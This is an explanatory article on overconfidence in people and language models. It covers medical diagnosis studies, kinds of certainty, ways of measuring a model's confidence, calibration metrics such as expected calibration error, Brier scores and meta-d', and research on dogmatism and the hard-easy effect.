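# Overconfidence and conviction without evidence in people and language models

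## What it means to be surer than the evidence allows

Moore and Dev (2017), in *Overconfidence*, define overconfidence as being "more confident than one deserves to be". They distinguish it from confidence and optimism, since a person can be very sure or very hopeful without being surer than the facts allow. Psychologists have studied overconfidence in people for decades, and computer scientists now also measure it in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one word after another.

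Medicine offers good examples because published research often lets us work out how sure a doctor ought to be. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care to estimate the probability of pneumonia in a described patient. She was a previously healthy 35-year-old smoker who had had fatigue and a productive cough for five days. She was increasingly short of breath, with a fever of 38.9°C and faint breath sounds low on the right side. The median estimate was 80%, rising to 95% if a chest X-ray was positive. Using the medical literature, an expert panel put the probability at 25–42% before the X-ray and 46–65% after a positive one.

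A positive film multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 2.57, which raises a probability of 42% (odds of 0.72 to 1) to 65% (1.86 to 1). A doctor who begins at 80% (4 to 1) ends at 91% even if she applies the correct factor. Most of the excess was there before anyone looked at a film. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same tendency among 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who gave estimates above the evidence in all six scenarios.

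Imagine one practitioner who gave the median answers. The *evidential support* for pneumonia is how probable pneumonia is on the evidence she has, at most 65%. Her *confidence* is the probability she assigns to it, and her *stated confidence* is the 95% she writes on the form. The last two can differ. Participants' remarks suggested to Morgan and colleagues that practitioners often do not think in probabilities, so a written 95% may be a loose translation of "that's pneumonia". We can't determine her confidence from her treatment decision either, because a doctor can sensibly treat at even odds if leaving pneumonia untreated is the worse mistake. Nearly all the practitioners would prescribe antibiotics after a positive film, but 72.5% would also prescribe them after a negative one, when the median estimate was only 50%.

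*Felt certainty* is a person's experience of being sure. *Conviction* is a firm belief that resists contrary evidence. The practitioners were too sure, but they did not show conviction, because a negative film moved their estimates by about the factor that the evidence warrants. A person can also have conviction without felt certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) describes a mother who cannot give up the belief that her son is innocent of a gruesome murder, even though doubt torments her.

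### Being right and being reasonable

Whether the woman has pneumonia is also separate from whether the practitioner was too sure. If she does have it, the practitioner's belief was true, but still firmer than the evidence allowed. A colleague who put the chance at 60% would have leaned towards the wrong diagnosis if she turned out to have bronchitis, but his estimate would still have been reasonable given what he knew.

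Morgan and colleagues could judge confidence without knowing any outcomes because they estimated the evidential support directly. One of their questions has an exact answer. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it catches every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 51 test positive and one of them is ill. A positive result therefore means about a 2% chance of disease, but the median answer was 95%.

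For most beliefs, such as the belief that Phoenix has more inhabitants than Denver, nobody can look up how sure a particular person ought to be. Researchers can count right answers, so they usually compare confidence with accuracy instead. On questions of this sort, 200 test-takers had an average confidence of 75% and got 45% right. The philosopher Kevin Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that concluding they were irrationally sure of themselves requires a further premise, which the studies leave out.

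He works with three quantities. *C* is a person's average confidence over a set of answers, *R* is the average confidence that would be rational given her evidence, and *T* is the share of the answers that are true. For answers she thinks more likely right than wrong, overconfidence means that *C* is higher than *R*. But a researcher can measure only *C* and *T* from a quiz, and a gap between them is a sign of overconfidence only if there is reason to expect *T* to be close to *R*.

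Dorst lists cases where it does not:

- A student learns geography from an outdated textbook and gets much of it wrong, through no fault in her reasoning.
- Someone who knows that a coin is biased 60% towards heads is 60% confident of heads on each of 100 tosses, and it lands heads 30 times.
- An urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. The rational confidence in heads is 60% for every toss, although it is clear beforehand that either all ten tosses or none will land heads.

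The biased coin is less troubling for quiz researchers than the urn or the textbook. Thirty heads would be about six standard deviations below the expected sixty, and luck that bad is very unlikely on a test with many independent questions. The urn and the textbook are harder to dismiss because a single hidden fact settles many answers at once, so a longer quiz doesn't help. Dorst grants that his scenarios are contrived, and he thinks accuracy is often good evidence of rationality. But he wants researchers to stop treating perfect *calibration* (agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right) as the mark of a rational mind. He wants them to first predict how far rational people would miss it on a given test, then compare real people with that prediction.

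His definition also classifies some cases differently from ordinary speech. He counts someone as overconfident when her confidence is nearer to 0 or 1 than her evidence makes rational. Morgan and colleagues asked practitioners how likely it was that a 45-year-old woman with a positive mammogram, but no symptoms or special risk of breast cancer, had the disease. The median estimate was 50%, while the evidence supported 3–9%. Ordinary speech would call the practitioners far too confident that she had cancer, but by his definition they were not confident enough, since they should have been more than 90% confident that she did not have it.

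### Two kinds of certainty

Philosophers distinguish psychological certainty, which Moon, in *Certainty*, describes as an extremely high degree of confidence, from epistemic certainty, which is a high degree of justification. Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, as opposed to what causes someone to hold it. In Moon's example, Fred can be certain that all vaccines are dangerous even if he has no good evidence. But "It is certain that the bomb went off at noon" is a claim about epistemic certainty, so it can be true only if there are good grounds for thinking that it did.

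The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines epistemic certainty more strictly, as the best standing a belief can have. One way to make this precise is to require that the person's grounds give the claim a probability of 1. But grounds can do this only if they themselves have a probability of 1, which requires further grounds, and so on without end unless some beliefs are certain in their own right. Very little meets such a standard, and an X-ray diagnosis falls far short of it. Someone can also be epistemically certain without feeling certain, if they have the best possible grounds but don't realise it and so hesitate.

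Moon links epistemic and psychological certainty through a norm formulated by the philosopher Bob Beddor, on which a claim is epistemically certain for a person exactly when she ought to be psychologically certain of it. David Hume's older maxim, that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", applies the same demand to every lower degree of confidence. People who call someone overconfident normally assume something like this maxim, but Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that it is false.

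### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used the one word for three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated and named.

*Overestimation* is thinking that one's performance was better than it was. A student who got three questions right on a ten-question quiz but believes she got five has overestimated her score.

*Overplacement* is overestimating how one ranks among others. For example, a student might think she got the best score in the class when half the class actually did better.

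*Overprecision* is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers typically test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains the true figure. If people's confidence matched their knowledge, about nine in ten of those ranges would contain the true figure. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, fewer than half do.

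A person can make one of these errors without the others. For example, someone who scored six may guess that she scored four, which is underestimation, and be far too sure of that guess, which is overprecision. In the most common experimental design, people answer a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then say how likely their answer is to be right. Anyone who is too sure has both overestimated her performance on that item and placed too much trust in her own knowledge, so researchers can't separate the two errors from the data. Moore and Healy reduce this overlap by asking people to estimate their score over a whole set of questions.

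### What "confidence" can mean for a language model

With a language model, the first difficulty is deciding what to measure. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Post-training* then turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Many models also write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer.

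*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) sorts the ways of measuring a model's confidence into three groups and illustrates them with the question of who directed *Fight Club*.

One family of confidence measures uses the probabilities from which the model generates its text. When asked who directed *Fight Club*, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If "David" gets 0.8, and "Fincher" then gets 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.76. Multiplying probabilities this way gives longer answers lower scores, so some researchers take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here about 0.87. In their illustration, Keeling and Street instead have the model mark "Fincher directed Fight Club" as true or false and read the probability of "True". Both methods measure the probability of particular wording in a particular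 context. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models and changed only the text before them. The same answers averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence rating.

Another family of methods measures confidence by how often a model repeats the same answer. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 separate trials, its confidence is around 95%. If it names him 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence is around 40%. But the spread of answers also depends on temperature, a user-controlled setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token. At a low enough temperature, nearly every trial gives the same answer, whatever the model has learned. Keeling and Street suggest that the least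 arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1.

The remaining measure is stated confidence, the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9. A stated figure is predicted text like everything else the model writes, although it looks like the most direct of the measures. *ConfTuner* (2025) explains that a model that prints "Confidence: 80%" has also assigned some probability to every other number it could have printed. Asking again can therefore produce a different reply. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), two ratings of the same answer correlated at 0.63, so the first accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the second.

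Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence implied by token probabilities on the same questions. A claim that a model is "90% confident" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

Researchers also haven't settled whether any of them reflects real confidence in the model. Keeling and Street think models plausibly have degrees of belief, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can train a separate program to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true from a model's internal activity while it processes the statement. So the model does hold information about truth, though not necessarily as a degree of belief. The model's own reports are weak evidence because training has made it good at reproducing how people write,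 including how they write about being sure. Even proof that a model has degrees of belief wouldn't show that it has experiences, since Keeling and Street point out that one can consistently attribute such states to a model and deny that it feels anything. When a model writes "I'm absolutely certain", it is stating a level of confidence, but neither that sentence nor the probabilities behind it are evidence that it feels certain.

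## How confidence is compared with accuracy

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara answer the same ten questions, each with two possible answers, and say how likely they are to be right each time. All three get seven right. Ann says 90% every time and Ben says 70% every time. Cara says 90% on six questions and gets them all right, then says 50% on the other four and gets one right. Ann is clearly too sure, but whether Ben's or Cara's confidence is better depends on the measure.

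A *calibration curve*, which computer scientists call a reliability diagram, plots the share of right answers at each level of confidence. If confidence matches accuracy at every level, all the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Ann's curve is a single point below the diagonal (90% confident, 70% right), and Ben's is a single point on it. Cara has one point above the diagonal (90% confident, 100% right) and one below it (50% confident, 25% right).

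The simplest way to reduce the curve to one number is the *overconfidence score*, which is average confidence minus the share of right answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applies this score, which comes from psychology, to language models. Ann scores 20 percentage points and Ben scores zero. Cara scores only 4, because her average confidence is 74% and she got 70% of the answers right. Her low score is misleading because she was underconfident on six questions and overconfident on four, and the two errors nearly cancel.

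*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, prevents this by ignoring the direction of each gap. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Cara is off by 0.10 on 60% of her answers and by 0.25 on the other 40%, so her ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.16. Ann's is 0.20 and Ben's is 0.

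Ben is perfectly calibrated and Cara is almost as far off as Ann, but Cara's confidence is much more useful. Someone who relied only on her 90% answers would make no mistakes, whereas Ben gives no hint about which three of his answers are wrong. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a model can push its ECE towards zero just by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

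### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both calibration and *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so Ann's score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. She would have got the same score by saying 50% every time. Ben's score is 0.21 and Cara's is 0.106.

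The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*: people get their best expected score by stating their actual confidence. Someone who is 70% confident expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, but a worse 0.25 if she says 90%. Experimenters therefore sometimes pay participants according to proper scoring rules, and researchers also use these rules to train people and models.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, show how to split the score into three parts:

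Brier score = base uncertainty + calibration term − discrimination term

The *base uncertainty* is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all or none are, so Brier scores from an easy test and a hard one may differ because of the tests themselves. The *calibration term* resembles ECE, but it squares the gaps. The *discrimination term*, which statisticians call resolution, measures how far the share of right answers at each level of confidence is from the overall share. Cara got 100% right at one level and 25% at the other, against 70% overall, so her term is 0.6 × 0.30² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.135. Ann and Ben each used a single level, so their terms are zero.

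| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90% | 70% | 74% |
| Right answers | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Overconfidence score | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Calibration term | 0.040 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Discrimination term | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.106 |

The contrast between Ben and Cara also appears in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several measures of confidence in small open models on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. One measure was stated confidence, converted from phrases into probabilities. Another was how far ten sampled answers to the same question agreed. Stated confidence had about half the ECE of agreement between samples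 (0.037 against 0.070), mainly because it stayed close to the overall accuracy, as Ben did. But its discrimination term was also half as large (0.032 against 0.064), and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147).

### The hit rate of 90% intervals

Researchers who use 90% ranges to test for overprecision measure the *hit rate*, the share of ranges that contain the true figure. A hit rate below 90% indicates overprecision, and one above 90% indicates that the ranges are too wide.

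A person could also score 90% without knowing anything about the questions, by giving nine ranges from zero to a trillion and one from 1 to 2, which would almost certainly miss. The hit rate therefore has to be read together with the width of the ranges, since two people who both score 90% may differ greatly in how much they know.

### Telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones

Researchers most often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to study discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them completely. Ann and Ben both have 0.5. Cara has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which make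 21 pairs. The right answer received higher confidence in 18 of these pairs, and the other three are ties, so her AUROC is 19.5/21, or 0.93.

To draw the curve, the researcher chooses a cut-off and treats every answer with a confidence above it as "confident". The researcher plots the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, then repeats this for every possible cut-off. With a cut-off between 50% and 90%, Cara is confident in six of her seven right answers and in none of her wrong ones.

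AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't measure calibration. Fleming and Lau imagine a woman who gets 60% of her answers right, and who says 90% whenever she is right and 80% whenever she is wrong. Her AUROC is a perfect 1, but her Brier score is 0.262, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every time. Someone who knew her habit could read "80%" as "wrong", but someone who took her numbers at face value would trust far too many of her answers.

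AUROC also depends on how good a person is at the task. Someone who guesses on every two-option question gets about half of them right, but she can't tell which ones, however good she is at judging her own knowledge. On an easier task, the same person would have some evidence for her answers and could use it to judge which were more likely to be right.

Psychologists try to separate these two abilities with signal detection theory, which models judgments made from noisy evidence. Suppose a person has to decide which of two squares contains more dots. Her impressions vary from trial to trial, clustering around one value when the right-hand square has more dots and around another when the left-hand square does. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is *d'* ("d-prime"). A *d'* of 0 means she is guessing, and a *d'* of about 1.1 gives 71% right answers if she doesn't favour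 one side.

An ideal observer would base her confidence on the same impression as her choice, and be more confident the more clearly that impression favoured one side. Researchers can calculate from her *d'* how well her confidence would separate right choices from wrong ones. *Meta-d'* reverses this calculation. It is the *d'* an ideal observer would need for her confidence to separate right choices from wrong ones as well as a person's actual confidence ratings do.

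Meta-*d'* and *d'* have the same units, so the ratio of meta-*d'* to *d'* measures how well confidence tracks errors at a given level of skill. A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence reflects all the evidence behind her choices. If her *d'* is 1.1 and her meta-*d'* is 0.77, the ratio is 0.7, and 30% of the evidence was lost between choosing and rating.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 such measures on large existing datasets. Meta-*d'* and AUROC both rose strongly when the task became easier. The ratio removed most of this dependence, though it slightly overcorrected. But the ratio was unstable. When the same people did 400 trials on each of several days, its day-to-day reliability was only 0.42 (1 would be perfect agreement), so one person's ratio from a single day is weak evidence of a lasting trait.

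The ratio also requires a task with two possible responses. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that an open question such as "Who directed *Fight Club*?" doesn't offer two responses, so *d'* can't be calculated from it. Some researchers substitute right and wrong answers for the two responses, but then *d'* and meta-*d'* both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does.

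### Dogmatic people and flickering dots

People who cling to their opinions might be more confident about everything, or they might be worse at noticing when they are wrong. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018) used meta-*d'* to tell these possibilities apart in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*.

The researchers first gave political questionnaires to 344 Americans and looked for groups of questions that the same person tended to answer similarly. One group measured what they call dogmatic intolerance, with statements such as "My opinions are right and will stand the test of time". People on the far left and far right scored higher on it than people in the middle. Two other groups measured authoritarianism and left-right orientation.

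People in two new samples, of 381 and 417 Americans, then judged which of two squares contained more flickering dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty for each person, aiming for about 71% correct answers. Participants made 60 judgments, rated the probability that each was right, and earned more if their ratings tracked their accuracy. The task had no obvious connection to politics, so a wish to protect their political opinions would not easily explain a difference in confidence.

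Dogmatism had no significant link to overconfidence, and more dogmatic participants were no less accurate, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The standardised coefficient linking dogmatism to meta-*d'*, which measures this separation, was −0.12 in the first sample and −0.13 in the second, where 0 means no link and −1 is roughly a perfect inverse link. Differences in meta-*d'* accounted for 1% and 1.4% of the variation in dogmatism. The link is so weak that if we picked two participants at random, the one with the lower meta-*d'* would be the more dogmatic only about 54% of the time.

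A second task tested how people respond to new evidence. After each choice, participants saw another set of dots, which always favoured the right answer, and then rated their confidence. Dogmatic participants responded to the extra dots much as others did when their choice had been right, but lowered their confidence less than others did when it had been wrong (coefficients of −0.15 and −0.10). Rollwage and colleagues compared three mathematical models of this. The model in which more radical participants gave a fixed boost to whichever option they had chosen explained differences between people modestly better than the other two. These participants did not seem to give less weight to the new dots.

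The pattern for authoritarianism was similar but weaker. More conservative participants were slightly more overconfident (coefficients of 0.15 and 0.12), but their meta-*d'* was not reliably lower. The researchers could tell this pattern from the other only because they measured overconfidence and discrimination separately.

The best reason to believe the main result is that it appeared in both samples. For the second sample, the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach. The link with meta-*d'* would also have been significant in a two-tailed test, but the link with new evidence would not. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of participants, mostly because the difficulty adjustment had failed. A combined measure of dogmatism and authoritarianism gave similar results with everyone included.

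Sixty judgments per person is a small sample. Rahnev compared scores from odd- and even-numbered trials and found an average correlation of only 0.42 with 50 trials, against 0.86 with 100. Such noise usually weakens correlations, so the true link may be stronger than the published one. The noise also makes it harder to rule out links the study didn't find. The coefficient for overconfidence was 0.07 in both samples, so dogmatic people may be slightly more overconfident too.

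### How the method can distort the result

**Binning.** ECE depends on how the researcher groups answers into bins. Putting all of Cara's answers into one bin from 50% to 100% would lower her ECE from 0.16 to 0.04, because gaps in opposite directions would cancel. When Ghosh and colleagues used 15 bins, stated confidence had a clearly lower ECE than a program that estimated confidence from the model's internal activity (0.037 against 0.050). With 10 bins, the two were almost equal (0.033 against 0.034).

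Equal-width bins also work poorly when nearly all the ratings are high, because the lower bins then contain few or no answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this by putting the same number of answers in each bin.

**Sample size.** Even a perfectly calibrated person usually has an ECE above zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) traces this to the dropped minus sign, because chance produces gaps between confidence and accuracy and every gap counts as positive. Suppose Cara really had a 90% chance of being right on six questions and a 50% chance on four. Her ECE would still average about 0.14 over many quizzes of this length, so her 0.16 is hardly evidence of poor calibration. Ann's result is somewhat better evidence, but even a person with a true 90% chance on every question gets seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time.

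Using fewer bins puts more answers in each, which reduces noise but lets more real errors cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the measured ECE can be too high or too low, depending on whether noise or cancellation has the larger effect.

People and models tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Choosing different questions can therefore change an overconfidence score, or even turn it into underconfidence. Michael and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and underconfident on science trivia. An overconfidence score is incomplete without a description of the test.

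The mix of questions also affects discrimination. If half the questions are very easy and half very hard, nearly anyone can get a good AUROC by giving the easy ones higher confidence. Keeping the difficulty constant, as Rollwage and colleagues did, is a better test of whether a person can detect her own errors.

What researchers can learn about confidence depends on how they ask people to report it. Ratings from 1 to 7 can show discrimination but not calibration, because a rating of 4 doesn't imply that any particular share of answers should be right. Fleming and Lau note that a single rating for a whole test can't show whether a person who rates herself too highly is reluctant to admit poor performance or unable to notice it.

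A language model's measured confidence can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Ghosh and colleagues measured models' confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering had a positive expected score only if the chance of being right was above two-thirds. The three measures barely agreed, with correlations of 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. The models gave a number of 90 or more on 87% of questions, but passed on 27% of those questions.

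The choice of rating scale also affects the comparison. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that six larger models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and that each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78–92% of its ratings, so bins based on such data are mostly empty. They also report a better ratio of meta-*d'* to *d'* on a scale from 0 to 20, but they calculate both quantities from confidence and correctness, which Cacioli warns against.

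**Marking.** All these measures also depend on the answers being marked correctly. Cacioli used a program that compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and it often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. Before he discovered this, he had reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00 across four models. After he corrected the marking, the correlation weakened to −0.80 on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

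## How overconfident people are about their knowledge and skill

### Answers that people call certain

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked volunteers general-knowledge questions and had them give the probability that each answer was right. When volunteers gave a probability of 100%, they were right only about 70–85% of the time, depending on the format of the question.

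A percentage scale stops at 100, so it can't distinguish people who are fairly certain from people who are extremely certain. The researchers therefore asked other volunteers to judge which of two causes of death was more common and to state their confidence as odds. When the volunteers gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been wrong about once in 101 answers, but they were wrong about 27% of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were wrong on 10–15% of answers.

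The participants may have been using big numbers loosely, so the researchers tested whether they would bet on their odds. The bet covered every answer to which a participant had given odds of at least 50 to 1. She would pay a dollar for each of these answers that was wrong. For each one, right or wrong, she would also draw a chip from a bag in which 2 of the 102 chips paid her a dollar. Anyone who believed her own odds should have expected at least to break even. Most people seem to have meant the odds they gave, since 39 of 42 said they would play, and 13 of 19 accepted when the researchers ran the game for real. About 12% of the answers they bet on in the real game were wrong, which is six times the break-even rate.

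### Ranges that should contain the answer

Overprecision also affects people who know a subject well. Collins, in *The three faces of overconfidence*, quotes a research review that found that when people gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer, fewer than half of the ranges did, across levels of expertise. The review accepts the criticism that ordinary people rarely use such ranges and may just be bad at producing them.

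Some of the misses come from inconsistency. If a person's ranges are the right width on average, but some are too narrow and others too wide, the narrow ones add more misses than the wide ones prevent, because most of the wide ones would have contained the answer anyway. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, separated this effect from a real tendency to make ranges too narrow. They concluded that the tendency was the main cause, and that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

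Moore and Healy found less overconfidence with a method that doesn't require people to name the ends of a range. They had 82 students take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes and spread 100% of probability over the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for another randomly chosen participant. From each set of probabilities, the researchers calculated a range that held about 90% of the probability. These ranges contained the actual score 73.1% of the time. The rate was 55.1% before the students saw a quiz and 85.6% after they had taken it. The students' ranges were wider when their estimates were further off (a correlation of 0.54 for their own scores), so they had some idea of when they were likely to be wrong.

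Krueger and Heck suggest in *The End of Overconfidence* that overprecision arises partly because researchers ask for such a high level of confidence, and they expect 50% ranges to be too wide. But Moore and Healy also checked ranges at confidence levels from 50% to 80%, and those were too narrow.

People are sometimes underprecise, spreading their predictions too widely. In *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, Prims and Moore (2017) asked people to guess the weights of ten people in photographs and then to predict how a random participant had scored. The variance of their predictions was 2.76 when correct guesses were easy to make and 3.43 when they were hard, while the actual variances were 1.07 and 1.24.

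### Forecasters who find out how they did

Some professionals are well calibrated. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service show little or no overconfidence, and all of them get regular feedback on their judgments. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred such forecasts, she can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days.

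Economic forecasters wait much longer for results and make far fewer forecasts. In *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024), Campbell and Moore studied decades of predictions about the American economy. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked company finance chiefs for ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the return on the American stock market, and only 36% of the ranges did.

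Experience without good feedback can even increase overconfidence. Prims and Moore point to police officers, who become more confident that they can detect lies as their careers go on. An officer who follows a case through to the verdict might wait years and still learn little about whether a suspect lied on the night of the arrest.

Comparing professions can't show that feedback explains the difference between them, because tomorrow's rain is also easier to predict than next year's economic growth. Feedback also doesn't always help. Moore and Healy's students learned their own score and another participant's after every quiz, yet their errors in estimating their scores showed no steady decline over 18 quizzes. A forecaster can learn from her past errors how much to trust her next forecast of rain, but the students could infer little about the next quiz from knowing that the last one was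 hard. A later section discusses training that uses feedback to improve calibration.

### Why hard tests and easy tests produce opposite errors

People also sometimes underrate themselves. On easy tests they often underestimate their scores, and on hard tests they often rank themselves too low compared with others. Moore and Healy explain both errors with a model in which people know little about their own performance and even less about everyone else's.

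Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz. The quiz turns out to be hard, and everyone scores 2. A woman who has just finished it has a rough impression of how she did, but she knows the impression could be wrong. She therefore settles on a guess between the 5 she expected and the 2 that her impression suggests. If she gives her impression a weight of 0.6, she guesses

5 + 0.6 × (2 − 5) = 3.2.

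Her impression tells her less about other people, since she may have done badly because the quiz was hard or because she was having a bad day. If she gives it a weight of only 0.2 when guessing the average score of others, she guesses

5 + 0.2 × (2 − 5) = 4.4.

She has overestimated her own score by 1.2 points. She also believes that she did 1.2 points worse than others, when she did equally well. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 8, she guesses 6.8 for herself and 5.6 for others, so she underestimates her own score and wrongly believes that she did better than the others.

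The weights depend on three kinds of uncertainty. Before the quiz, she is unsure how easy it will be (variance *vS*) and how much better or worse than average she will do (*vL*). Afterwards, her impression of her own score contains some error (*vE*). If her uncertainty in each case follows a normal distribution, the best weights are:

- for her own score, (*vS* + *vL*) / (*vS* + *vL* + *vE*)
- for the average score of others, *vS* / (*vS* + *vL* + *vE*)

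Variances of 1, 2 and 2 give the weights of 0.6 and 0.2 above. The formula that Moore and Healy print for guessing one's own score is actually the formula for guessing the quiz average from the same impression. This error doesn't affect their predictions about over- and underestimation, which require only that the guess fall between the prior expectation and the impression.

This woman makes the best guesses she can from what she knows, so she isn't overconfident by Dorst's definition. To make their predictions, Moore and Healy only need to assume that people's estimates fall between what they expected and what they experienced. They don't claim that real people calculate as well as she does.

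Their students behaved much as the model predicts:

| | Hard quizzes | Medium quizzes | Easy quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.71 | 5.92 | 8.86 |
| Average estimate of own score | 1.50 | 5.93 | 8.64 |
| Overestimation | +0.79 | +0.01 | −0.22 |
| Overplacement | −1.36 | +0.04 | +0.48 |

Before the quizzes, the students expected both themselves and others to score 5.36 on average, so the overplacement on easy quizzes didn't come from a general belief that they were better than other people. With prior expectations and quiz difficulty held constant, each extra point a student scored raised her estimate of her own score by 0.86 points, but her estimate of the other person's by only 0.31.

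The model also explains why overestimation and overplacement can be positively correlated across people but negatively correlated across quizzes. Among students taking the same quiz, those who overestimated their scores more also tended to overplace themselves more (an average correlation of 0.29). But quizzes that produced more overestimation tended to produce less overplacement (−0.64). Krueger and Heck reproduced this reversal by simulating 5,000 people who had no wish to look good and whose estimates of themselves tracked the truth better than their estimates of others. The correlation was 0.25 across individuals and −0.98 across the averages at each true score.

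Moore and Healy use the model to explain why smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer but also believe they are at less risk than other smokers. Both findings make sense if people overestimate a rare danger for themselves, and overestimate it even more for others because they know less about other people.

The model predicts where a person's best guess will fall, but it doesn't explain overprecision, the tendency to put too narrow a range around that guess.

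### How noise and question selection create a hard-easy effect

Psychologists disagree about how much of the hard-easy effect reflects a real bias, because random error and the choice of questions can both make people look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

*Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that random error can make the same person look both overconfident and underconfident. For example, a woman might have a 70% chance of being right on half her answers and a 90% chance on the other half, with her stated confidence equally likely to be 10 points too low, exactly right or 10 points too high. On average she is 80% confident and gets 80% right, so she has no overall bias. But she is right only 90% of the time when she says she is 100% confident, and 70% of the time when she says she is 60% confident.

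But she says 100% only when her true chance is 90% and her error happens to be upward, so she gets 90% of those answers right and looks overconfident. She says 60% only when her true chance is 70% and her error is downward, so she looks underconfident on those answers. Both biases disappear if we instead group her answers by their true chance of being right.

This complicates the results of Fischhoff and colleagues, who selected the answers that people were surest of. Some of those answers must have been selected because random error raised people's stated confidence. But such errors can't explain why people's average confidence over a whole test is higher than their accuracy, because unbiased errors cancel in the average.

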